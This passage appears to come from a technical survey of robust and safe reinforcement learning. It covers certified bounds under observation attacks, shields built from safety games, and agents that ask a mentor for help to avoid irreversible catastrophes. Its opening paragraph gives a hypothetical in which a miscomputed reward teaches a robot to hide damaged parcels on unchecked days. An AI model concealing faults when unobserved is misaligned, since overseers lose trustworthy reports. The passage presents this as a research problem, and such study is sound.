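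The reward must also be correct on the levels that expose the agent. If the simulator calculates it from the inspectors' reports, the robot loses no reward by hiding a damaged parcel on an unchecked day. Hiding the parcel then has no regret, while honestly reporting the damage has some. The adversary would pick those days, and training on them would teach the robot not to report damage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may well be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there.

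They also hope that the approach will improve as AI does, since a more capable system can serve as a more capable adversary. A stronger adversary should help find rare levels on which the agent pursues the wrong goal. If the reward is faulty, however, a stronger adversary would also be better at finding levels on which the agent does what people want but the reward favours something else.

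## Proving bounds on a trained policy and enforcing safety with a shield

Adversarial training can leave an agent open to attacks that nobody tried. A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every attack within a threat model. Known attacks give an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the strongest known attack lowers the return to 60 and a certificate guarantees 40, the worst-case return lies between 40 and 60. A shield instead blocks the policy's dangerous actions, without proving anything about the policy.

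### Passing intervals through the network

The simplest certificate shows that no permitted disturbance changes the agent's chosen action. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces each input with an interval of width 2ε, then calculates, layer by layer, intervals that contain every value the network could produce.

Suppose a robot has two sensor readings, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and chooses between braking and driving on with this small network:

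h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Q(brake) = 2h₁ − h₂

Q(drive) = h₁ + h₂

Without a disturbance, Q(brake) is 1.7 and Q(drive) is 1.0, so the robot brakes. If an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. These ranges give a lower bound of 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 for Q(brake) and an upper bound of 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4 for Q(drive). Because 1.1 is less than 1.4, the bounds don't prove that the robot will brake.

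Bounding the difference between the two scores works better:

Q(brake) − Q(drive) = h₁ − 2h₂ ≥ 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1

The difference is always positive, so the robot brakes whatever the attacker does. Even this bound is pessimistic, because it assumes that h₁ is at its minimum, which requires x₁ to be 0.4, while h₂ is at its maximum, which requires x₁ to be 0.6. The smallest difference an attacker can cause is 0.3. Comparing the separate ranges certifies disturbances up to 0.07, and bounding the difference certifies them up to about 0.117, but the robot's action stays the same up to 0.175. In a large network, such overestimates can build up from layer to layer.

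The same intervals can help the agent choose an action. A deployed agent sees only the disturbed observation, but the true state lies within ε of it, so the agent can calculate the lowest Q-value each action could have and take the action whose lowest value is highest. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) added this rule to trained Q-networks, which reduced collisions in a navigation task and raised the reward in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The guarantee concerns the network's own estimates, so the rule doesn't correct a network that wrongly gives a dangerous action a high value.

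### From certified actions to a certified return

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) summarizes how often the interval method succeeds using the *action certification rate*, the share of actions in an undisturbed run that no permitted attack could change. If the rate is 100 percent and the environment has no randomness, an attacked run from the same start is identical to the undisturbed one and earns the same return. At 99 percent, an attacker might change five actions in a 500-step run, and changing any of them could lead to states with no certified actions.

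Zhang and colleagues point out that even a rate of 100 percent in Pong does not prove that the agent is robust from every starting condition. Almost any disturbance slightly changes a continuous action, such as the force on a joint. The method can bound the size of this change, but bounding the return also requires knowing how the environment responds.

### Averaging over random noise

Another way to certify an agent is to add random noise to its observations.

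*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) averages an agent's Q-values over many copies of each observation, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. The averaged Q-values change gradually as the observation changes, so a small disturbance cannot change the agent's action when that action's average is clearly higher than the rest.

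Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest average Q-values, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. Wu and colleagues proved that the action stays the same for every disturbance smaller than the *certified radius*

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With q₁ = 0.7, q₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × 0.524, or about 0.026. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the disturbance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A disturbance of this length, spread evenly over an 84 by 84 pixel image, changes each pixel by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings them closer together, so raising σ can shrink the radius.

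The agent can only estimate the averages, which Wu and colleagues did with 10,000 noisy copies per step. Allowing for sampling error at 95 percent confidence reduces the radius in this example to 0.023. If the two best actions differ by less than about 2.4 percent of the range, the method certifies nothing at that step. In Pong, the radius was small just after the ball started moving towards the opponent, when the agent's moves hardly matter, and grew as the ball came back.

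### A bound on the whole episode

An agent can make many harmless mistakes and still win, so requiring every action to stay the same asks for too much. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly. Their agent adds fresh noise to each observation once and acts on the result. Because the noise partly hides a small disturbance, the disturbance cannot make any outcome much more or less likely. If the agent reaches a given score with probability at least p when nobody interferes, then under attack

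P(the agent reaches the score) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

The budget B is the Euclidean length of all the disturbances in an episode taken together. The attacker may concentrate them on decisive moments and adapt to what has happened so far. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in the worst possible environment, an attacker can do no better than to use the entire budget on the first observation.

Suppose an agent wins 9,640 of 10,000 noisy rounds. Its designer can then be 95 percent confident that it wins with probability at least 0.95. The theorem guarantees a win probability of at least 74 percent if B equals σ, 36 percent if B is twice σ, and 9 percent if B is three times σ. The 95 percent confidence concerns the chance that the sample misled the designer, not the agent's chance of winning.

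These budgets are small for images. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 1/255 for 100 steps takes a budget of about 3.3. Even with σ = 1, the full range from black to white, the guaranteed win probability would be only 5 percent. Interval methods suit this attack better because they limit the change to each pixel separately.

Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on a one-round version of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, and three other tasks. In Pong and CartPole, they could guarantee smoothed agents a higher average return than undefended agents earned under attack. Smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but the attack may have been weak. The theorem's bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because Kumar and colleagues constructed an environment and policy that do exactly as badly as it allows. The certificates did not extend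 well to a full game of Pong.

### How loose the bounds are

Wu and colleagues compared three bounds on the return with the results of actual attacks. Suppose returns range from 0 to 100, an episode lasts 500 steps, σ is 0.1, and the attacker can add a disturbance of length 0.005 at each step. The first bound subtracts 89 from the agent's average return under noise, so an agent that averages 90 gets a guarantee of 1. Wu and colleagues call this bound "too loose to have any practical usage."

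Their second bound is on the median, which in the same example is at least the 13th percentile of the returns without an attack. If 87 percent of noisy episodes score 80 or more, the median return under attack is at least 80. Wu and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover attackers who adapt during the episode. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers such attackers and gives the same formula, since a limit of ε per step over H steps amounts to a total budget of ε√H.

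The third bound comes from a search that starts from a fixed state in an environment without randomness. The search uses the certified radii to identify which actions an attacker could cause in each state, and it follows every resulting branch. The bound is the lowest return it finds. Over a wide range of attack sizes, this bound equalled the return under an actual attack, so no higher bound was possible. In Pong, however, it gave a useful guarantee only for small attacks.

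The search time can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If an attacker can choose between two actions at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion branches. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps in the Atari games but only 10 in CartPole and a driving task. Their confidence level also applies to each state separately, so if an attacker could change the action in 14 states, 95 percent confidence in each gives less than 50 percent confidence in the whole bound. Allowing an error of 0.05 percent per state would fix this, giving 95 percent confidence over 100 states and widening the sampling margins by only about 60 percent.

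Some agents earned the same return under attack but had very different certified guarantees, so certificates can reveal differences that attacks miss. Among the methods tested, Radial had the strongest certificates on the road-crossing game Freeway, and the smoothness penalty computed by convex relaxation had the strongest on Pong. Some Freeway agents played equally well with σ = 4, four times the full brightness range. Their actions presumably depended little on the image, which makes an agent easy to certify but may not suit a harder task.

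In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) bound the average return by solving a convex optimization problem over the sampled returns. They used 10,000 episodes and 99 percent confidence. Their bounds were higher than those of Kumar and colleagues for large budgets, especially on Freeway. In CartPole, the calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 for the earlier method. Their method also covers attackers who replace a limited number of actions, provided that the agent sometimes takes the worst action at random, both in training and in use.

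### Certificates for cautious objectives

A guarantee on the average return can hide a few very bad episodes. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended the method of Mu and colleagues to an objective that gives bad episodes more weight:

U = (1/β) · ln E( e^(βR) ), with β below 0

Here R is the return. When β is close to zero, U is close to the average return, and a more negative β makes the agent more cautious. In the earlier example, the long route always returns 0.8, while the short cut returns 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. With β = −3, U is about 0.78 for the short cut and 0.8 for the long route, so a cautious agent takes the long route even though the short cut has the higher average.

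To calculate a lower bound on U, Li and colleagues first bound how much an attack can change the distribution of episodes. They assume that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. For the two kinds of budget they tested, the proof by Kumar and colleagues that early spending is the worst case supports this assumption. For a disturbance of total size ε, the total variation distance between episodes with and without the attack is at most

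2Φ( ε/(2σ) ) − 1

The certificate is the lowest value of U over all distributions within this distance.

Li and colleagues trained agents with different values of β and compared their certificates in Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. Moderately cautious training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even for the plain average return. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8.

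The maintenance problem suggests why. Repairing a worn machine costs 2, but letting it reach the last stage of wear costs 5. Cautious agents repair earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the wear is less likely to change their decision. Agents that are too cautious repair so early that the extra repairs cost more than they save.

The advantage was largest for large attack budgets, where the guarantees are weakest. In Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, the distance is already 0.95, so an attacker can move 95 percent of the probability to the worst episodes. The certificate then depends almost entirely on how bad those episodes are, which is what cautious training aims to improve.

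### Shields and safety games

A bound on an agent's return does not limit the harm it can cause. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) therefore looks for the largest disturbance under which an agent still obeys its safety constraints. A shield enforces such constraints while the agent runs, regardless of what the agent has learned.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from a safety rule and an *abstraction*, a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The rule must describe something that should never happen, such as a tank overflowing. The abstraction doesn't need to include the probability of each response. Together they define a game in which the environment makes whichever possible move is worst for the agent. The *winning region* is the set of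 states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield blocks every action that could lead out of it.

Suppose a warehouse aisle has five squares in a row, with parcels at the dead end in square 5. An alcove beside square 4 has room for the robot but not for the forklift that drives up and down the aisle. On each turn, the robot moves at most one square, and then the forklift does the same. They must never share a square. The designer works backwards from collisions to find out when the robot is safe in square 5:

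| Forklift's position | What the robot can do from square 5 | Can it stay safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Square 4 | Nothing, because the forklift blocks the way out and can hit it next | No |
| Square 3 | Stay, and the forklift moves to square 4, or move to square 4, where the forklift can hit it | No |
| Square 2 | Move to square 4, then into the alcove before the forklift arrives | Yes |
| Square 1 | Stay for one more turn, or leave | Yes |

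The shield lets the robot enter square 5 only when the forklift is in square 1, since from square 2 the forklift could reach square 3 and trap the robot. Once the forklift reaches square 2, the shield makes the robot leave, although a collision is still three forklift moves away. It does this even if the driver would always stop for a robot, because the abstraction allows for a driver who doesn't stop.

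Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example, a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

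A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice when that choice is unsafe. The second kind works with a policy that is already trained. If this kind of shield is used during training, it has to stay in place afterward, because the agent may never learn to avoid mistakes that the shield always corrects.

In a simulated driving task, an unshielded car still crashed at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The shield needed only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing how well the agent played.

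### When the shield's model is wrong

The agents in these experiments learned by model-free methods, but their shields required a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage of their method but argue that it is unavoidable, because judging whether an action is safe requires knowing what it might lead to. The model can be much simpler than the real environment, but it must include every possible behavior of the environment that affects safety.

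Suppose the designer has underestimated the forklift, which can actually move two squares per turn. The robot enters square 5 while the forklift is in square 1, the forklift moves to square 3, and the robot is trapped. A shield with the correct model would never let the robot enter square 5, so the robot would never fetch a parcel. If the designer instead overestimates the forklift's speed, the shield can stop the robot from fetching parcels even when it would be safe to do so.

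In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the agent wins if an event occurs that the abstraction rules out, so the shield permits every action from then on. A designer could instead stop the robot when such an event occurs.

A shield also depends on its sensors. The Seaquest shield read the oxygen level and depth from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. If an attacker can make a forklift in square 3 appear to be in square 1, the warehouse shield will send the robot into the trap. Interval and smoothing certificates cover small sensor errors, but not a forklift that moves unexpectedly.

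Designers can relax the requirement for a complete model, but the guarantee is then weaker. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) concerns environments that behave randomly, where a shield can block actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Small risks still add up over many actions, as they did for the robot that kept lifting the crate under an unstable shelf. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses the problem that a shield built for one safety rule may not suit another.

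Learning the model from data adds another source of error, because the recordings may not include a rare move that an adversary driving the forklift could make every time. A shield learned from recordings can therefore guarantee safety with some probability against the recorded behaviour, but not against everything the forklift can do.

### Comparing what the methods require

| | Interval certificate | Smoothing certificate | Shield |
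|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer specifies | Limit on the disturbance | Limit on the disturbance and amount of noise | Safety rule and model of the dynamics |
| Access to the network's weights | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Main cost | Calculating intervals at every step | 10,000 sample episodes, or 10,000 noisy copies per step | Building the model and solving the game |
| Examples of scale | Individual actions in Pong | One round of Pong, 250 steps of Freeway | 15-by-9 grid, tank game with 602 states |

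To compute a smoothing certificate, the designer must run thousands of episodes in an environment but does not have to describe how it works. The certificate applies only to that environment, so one computed in a simulator does not carry over to a warehouse whose floor differs from the simulated one.

The computation a shield requires depends on the number of states in the abstraction, not on the size of the policy network, so the same shield could protect an agent with a much larger network. The number of states grows quickly with the number of moving things. If a robot and three workers can each be in any of 1,000 places, their positions alone give 10¹² combinations. The designer can keep the abstraction small by leaving out workers who are too far away to matter, but then has to be right about how fast they can arrive.

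## Learning when a single mistake cannot be undone

A shield requires a model of what each action can lead to, and adversarial training requires episodes in which failure does no lasting harm. Some agents have neither and must learn while they work, in environments where one wrong action can ruin everything that follows.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a high reward forever, and the other to a state that gives a low reward forever. The agent cannot go back and has no information about which action is which.

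Suppose an agent has a million steps, each with a reward of 1 in Heaven or 0 in Hell. Two possible worlds differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven. An agent that takes the first action with probability p ends up in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so in at least one world the agent's expected regret is at least about half a million, whatever its learning algorithm. The agent can tell which world it is in from its first reward after acting, but by then it cannot undo a mistake.

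*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a similar pair of worlds and calls the bad state a *trap*. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning exclude traps by assuming either that the agent can get from any state to any other or that the environment resets after every episode. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as performing perfectly because no policy could do better there.

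Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. A warehouse robot that keeps trying random moves beside the loading dock will sooner or later fall off the edge.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a general version of this. They studied agents that eventually perform as well as possible from their current position in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, in case something it has neglected is better. If no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 every conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself if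 it tried.

An agent that must avoid traps therefore needs information that it did not get by trial and error. This information can come from estimates of how risky each action is, or from a mentor who already knows what to do.

### Bandits with catastrophes

A *bandit* is a decision problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and its choices do not change the state of the world. An idea of Jessica Taylor's, an AI alignment researcher, leads to a bandit model of learning to avoid catastrophes. At each of T steps, an adversary gives every option i a reward R(i) between 0 and 1 and a probability C(i) of catastrophe. The net payoff is

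M(i) = R(i) − C(i)/τ

Here τ is the designer's tolerance for risk, which might be as small as 10⁻²⁰. At that value, a catastrophe that is certain to happen would cancel 10²⁰ steps of perfect reward.

The agent chooses an option and then tosses a biased coin to decide how to use it. On an *exploration step*, it observes the option's reward and risk but earns nothing, and a catastrophe does no damage because the option runs only in a simulation or before human judges. This is similar to consulting Christiano's catastrophe oracle. On a *deployment step*, the payoff counts but the agent does not observe it. The agent's regret is how much less it earns from its deployment steps than the best single option would have earned over all T steps.

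The regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm grows with the range of the payoffs, which is about 10²⁰ here. The model therefore caps the penalty at a number z:

S(i) = R(i) − min( C(i)/τ, z )

The cap would be reckless by itself, because the agent would treat a certain disaster as no worse than a risk of zτ. The agent therefore explores with probability at least C(i)/(zτ), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Wherever the cap changes the payoff, the agent always explores, so the dangerous option never takes effect. Everywhere else, S and M are equal.

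In the model, z equals T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million steps. Each option the agent deploys has a risk of at most 10τ, or 10⁻¹⁹, so the total risk over the million steps is at most 10⁻¹³.

The agent chooses options with Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. It always explores with probability at least γ = T^(−1/6), and it divides each observed payoff by the probability of exploring, which makes its estimates correct on average. The estimates can range up to z/γ = T^(1/3). Exp3's regret is of order √T times this range, so it is of order T^(5/6).

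The number of exploration steps has the same order. The minimum rate accounts for γT = T^(5/6) of them. The others occur when the risk forces the agent to explore, and each of these adds a penalty of z. The model assumes that some option never carries any risk, and this option's total payoff cannot be negative, so an agent with low regret on the capped payoffs cannot collect penalties adding up to much more than T. The risk therefore forces at most about T/z = T^(5/6) exploration steps. When T is a million, T^(5/6) is 100,000. Neither bound depends on τ.

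### Checking the bandit argument

The original proof has some gaps, but closing them changes the bounds by no more than logarithmic factors. Its count of exploration steps omits the γT steps from the minimum rate. It also applies Exp3's bound on expected regret to every run, which requires a variant of Exp3 with a high-probability guarantee. Since the best option is known only in hindsight, the bound on the estimation error must hold for every option at once.

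The constants are a bigger limitation. With ten options and a million steps, Exp3's part of the regret bound alone is about 1.4 million. An agent that explored at every step and never earned anything would have a regret of at most one million, so the bound becomes informative only for longer runs.

The assumption of a risk-free option is reasonable for a warehouse robot that can stop where it is, but not for a car on a motorway, which cannot stop without risk.

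The assumption about risk estimates is much stronger. The agent does not know C(i), so the model supplies an overestimate of how often it should explore. This estimate must never be too low, and its total over all steps must stay within a constant factor of the ideal total. In the example, it must flag every option with a risk above 10⁻¹⁹ without raising too many false alarms. A designer with such a detector would already have solved most of the safety problem.

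This assumption is even stronger because the agent commits to its exploration probabilities before the adversary sets the risks. An unrestricted adversary could attach a catastrophe to whichever option the agent was least likely to explore. The assumption rules this out. The adversary can still change the rewards freely, but it can create only risks that the agent's estimates already cover.

### Constant questions or near-certain catastrophe

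A mentor can replace the risk estimates. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ(x, a), which the agent never observes, is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe on input x. The product of the payoffs over all steps is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

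The agent can learn from a similar input because of an assumption called *local generalization*:

| μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′) | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

Copying what the mentor did on another input thus adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret in general approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. This means that, in the worst case, the agent almost surely causes a catastrophe that its mentor would never cause.

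The proof draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action carries a small risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. The agent has to guess in these and is wrong in about half of them, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action has, on average, only a one in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding it to about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

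The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about every one. With a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would have at least a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe even if it was always wrong. If questions become rare enough, there is always a suitable number in between.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

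The mentor's rule in this construction has one arbitrary part for each section. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues obtain positive results by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

They measure complexity by the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible way. Rules of the form "brake if a person is closer than some threshold" make up a class of dimension 1, while the example with 10,000 sections has dimension 10,000. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the adversary is *smooth*, meaning that it chooses a distribution of states that is not too concentrated instead of an exact state. If the adversary can choose exact states, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. The class of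 threshold rules has an infinite Littlestone dimension, even though its VC dimension is 1.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to agents that must earn reward in an environment with infinitely many states and no resets. Its algorithm comes from three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. **From constant answers to occasional ones.** Start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and hears the correct answer after every step. Ask the mentor with probability k/T at each step, and train the algorithm only on those answers. If it would make R(k) mistakes in k steps with constant answers, it now makes at most (T/k) · R(k) mistakes in T steps.
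2. **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** Before acting on a prediction, find the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took the same action. If it is more than ε away, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and record it. Otherwise follow the prediction. Local generalization limits the cost of each remaining mistake to Lε.
3. **From few catastrophes to high reward.** Run the same algorithm in a Markov decision process. Its regret, compared with the mentor's total reward, is at most T + 1 times the bound from the second reduction.

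The third reduction works because it in effect treats drifting away from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. If the agent ends up somewhere the mentor would not have gone with probability q, it can lose up to one unit of reward at each of T steps, so its expected loss can reach about qT. The reduction also assumes that similar states lead to similar next states when the agent copies the mentor. Regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes every choice, so if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly T.

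Suppose that each state is a single number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the predictor makes at most one mistake when it receives every answer. Over a million steps, the algorithm sets k to about 32,000 and ε to 0.001. It makes at most about 32 mistakes, which is a million divided by 32,000. The loss from each mistake is at most 0.001, so the total loss is at most about 0.032. Multiplying this by a million gives a regret of at most about 32,000. The algorithm also asks roughly 32,000 random questions. Unfamiliar states add roughly a thousand questions for each action, since the records only have to cover the range from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.001.

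In n dimensions, the algorithm sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Theorem 10 states that its regret and its number of questions both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithms and factors for L, the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the states. The exponent is always below 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both fall to zero. The table ignores constants.

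| Dimensions | Exponent | Regret, or questions, in a million steps | Distance ε | Steps needed for an average of 0.032 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 0.001 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10⁹ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 0.28 | 10³³ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 930,000 | 0.87 | 10³⁰³ |

With ten dimensions, the agent may ask about more than half of its first million steps, because its records have to cover the whole space and the number needed grows as 1/εⁿ. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than linear when n is large, and they suggest starting the agent with recorded demonstrations.

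They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, requires full observation of the state, and relies on exact distances between states. The agent must be able to find the distance to the nearest relevant record, though it does not need to know how to represent its situation so that similar states are close together. Finding that distance amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

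### Delegative and pessimistic agents

Kosoy's earlier agent can do better than its mentor, here called an advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must be *sane*, meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and always has some minimum chance of taking an optimal action.

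At intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, since a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates the step to the advisor, then updates its beliefs using the advisor's choice and the result. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

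With discount factor γ, the agent's average regret per step relative to the optimal policy is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and it delegates on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. For γ = 0.999999, which means planning about a million steps ahead, these come to 0.032 and 32, ignoring constants. But the regret bound also contains the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which raises the bound to 1, the most an agent could lose.

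*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a countably infinite set of world models, which can include every environment that a computer could simulate. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

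Pessimism of this kind discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes defers to a mentor. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

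Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose the designer fears some event E, such as a shelf collapse, but does not know how to describe it to the agent. For the true model, the set also contains a copy that makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can tell the two apart, so the copy's probability stays in fixed proportion to that of the true model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either chooses another action or defers to the mentor. With w for the initial probability of the true model and c for the copy's share relative to it, Theorem 11 states that

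P(the agent ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/(c · w)

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, reducing this probability to 1 percent requires a β of 0.9999999. But a designer who cannot describe E does not know c, and so cannot calculate a safe β. The theorem also applies to harmless events, so a very pessimistic agent leaves most new things to its mentor. Still, it need not copy the mentor exactly. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time.

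*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements an agent that chooses actions by their worst-case value, without a mentor. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in a problem that gave no basis for assigning probabilities to hypotheses. The implementation handles only small problems in which the state never changes. Worst-case reasoning alone does not solve Heaven or Hell either, because both actions have the same worst case.

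| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Any environment in a countable set of models | Infinitely many states, with a measure of similarity |
| What the mentor must do | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally | Avoid the catastrophe, for the safety result | Follow a fixed policy from a known class |
| Long-run reward | Close to optimal | At least the mentor's | Close to the mentor's or better |
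| Questions | Order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | Probability falls to zero, at no stated rate | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Main obstacle | Bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses | No practical way to compute it in general | Exponent close to 1 in high dimensions |

### An adversary who imitates familiar states

The second reduction lets an adversary choose every state, as long as the mentor's policy is simple enough. The adversary gains little by putting the robot in states close to familiar ones, because local generalization ensures that the recorded actions are nearly safe there. A state that only looks familiar is much more dangerous. When an attacker replays footage of an empty aisle, as in the earlier example, the distance to the nearest record is zero, so the robot does not ask for help.

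This attack breaks local generalization, since what the robot observes no longer determines which actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that without this assumption, no agent can both ask rarely and avoid catastrophe in the worst case, even with random inputs and a very simple class of mentor policies. In their construction, the right action is different in one hidden section, and a single mistake is fatal. With a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 32,000 sections, the agent has at most about a 3 percent chance of asking about the hidden section, but it will typically pass through it about 30 times.

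Small changes to the observations can also add up. If an attacker shifts each observation by a distance ρ, the agent may copy what the mentor would do in the state it appears to be in, raising the risk by as much as Lρ at each step. The algorithm limits the agent to about 32 mistakes in the one-dimensional example, but the attacker can add this risk at all million steps. To keep the total added risk below 3 percent with L = 1, ρ would have to be below 0.00000003.

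Cohen and Hutter's guarantee has a similar gap. It covers only events defined by the agent's record of observations, rewards and actions, so it does not cover harm that an attacker keeps out of that record.

An adversary can also keep showing the agent unfamiliar states so that it keeps asking its mentor for help. In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, the bound on these questions grows with the nth power of the distance between the most dissimilar states, where n is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, doubling this distance multiplies the bound by 1,024, though the agent never asks more than once per step. An agent that always asks may be safe, but it saves the mentor no work, and a tired mentor may start answering carelessly.

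### A corrupted mentor

*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested agents that learned from an expert's data and found that bad advice can be worse than none. A mistaken expert, who usually chose at random among the wrong actions, at worst did not help. An adversarial expert usually gave data that suited a different world. When this expert was rarely truthful, the agent came to believe in the false world and had higher regret than an agent with no expert. When the expert was truthful often enough, the agent still reached zero regret.

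The guarantees in this section are more fragile, because one false answer can invalidate them. Suppose an attacker takes over the advisor's controls once and drives Kosoy's robot towards the edge of the loading dock. Under the true hypothesis, this action is a trap in the robot's current state, and a sane advisor would never take it. The agent therefore assigns the true hypothesis a probability of zero and never considers it again.

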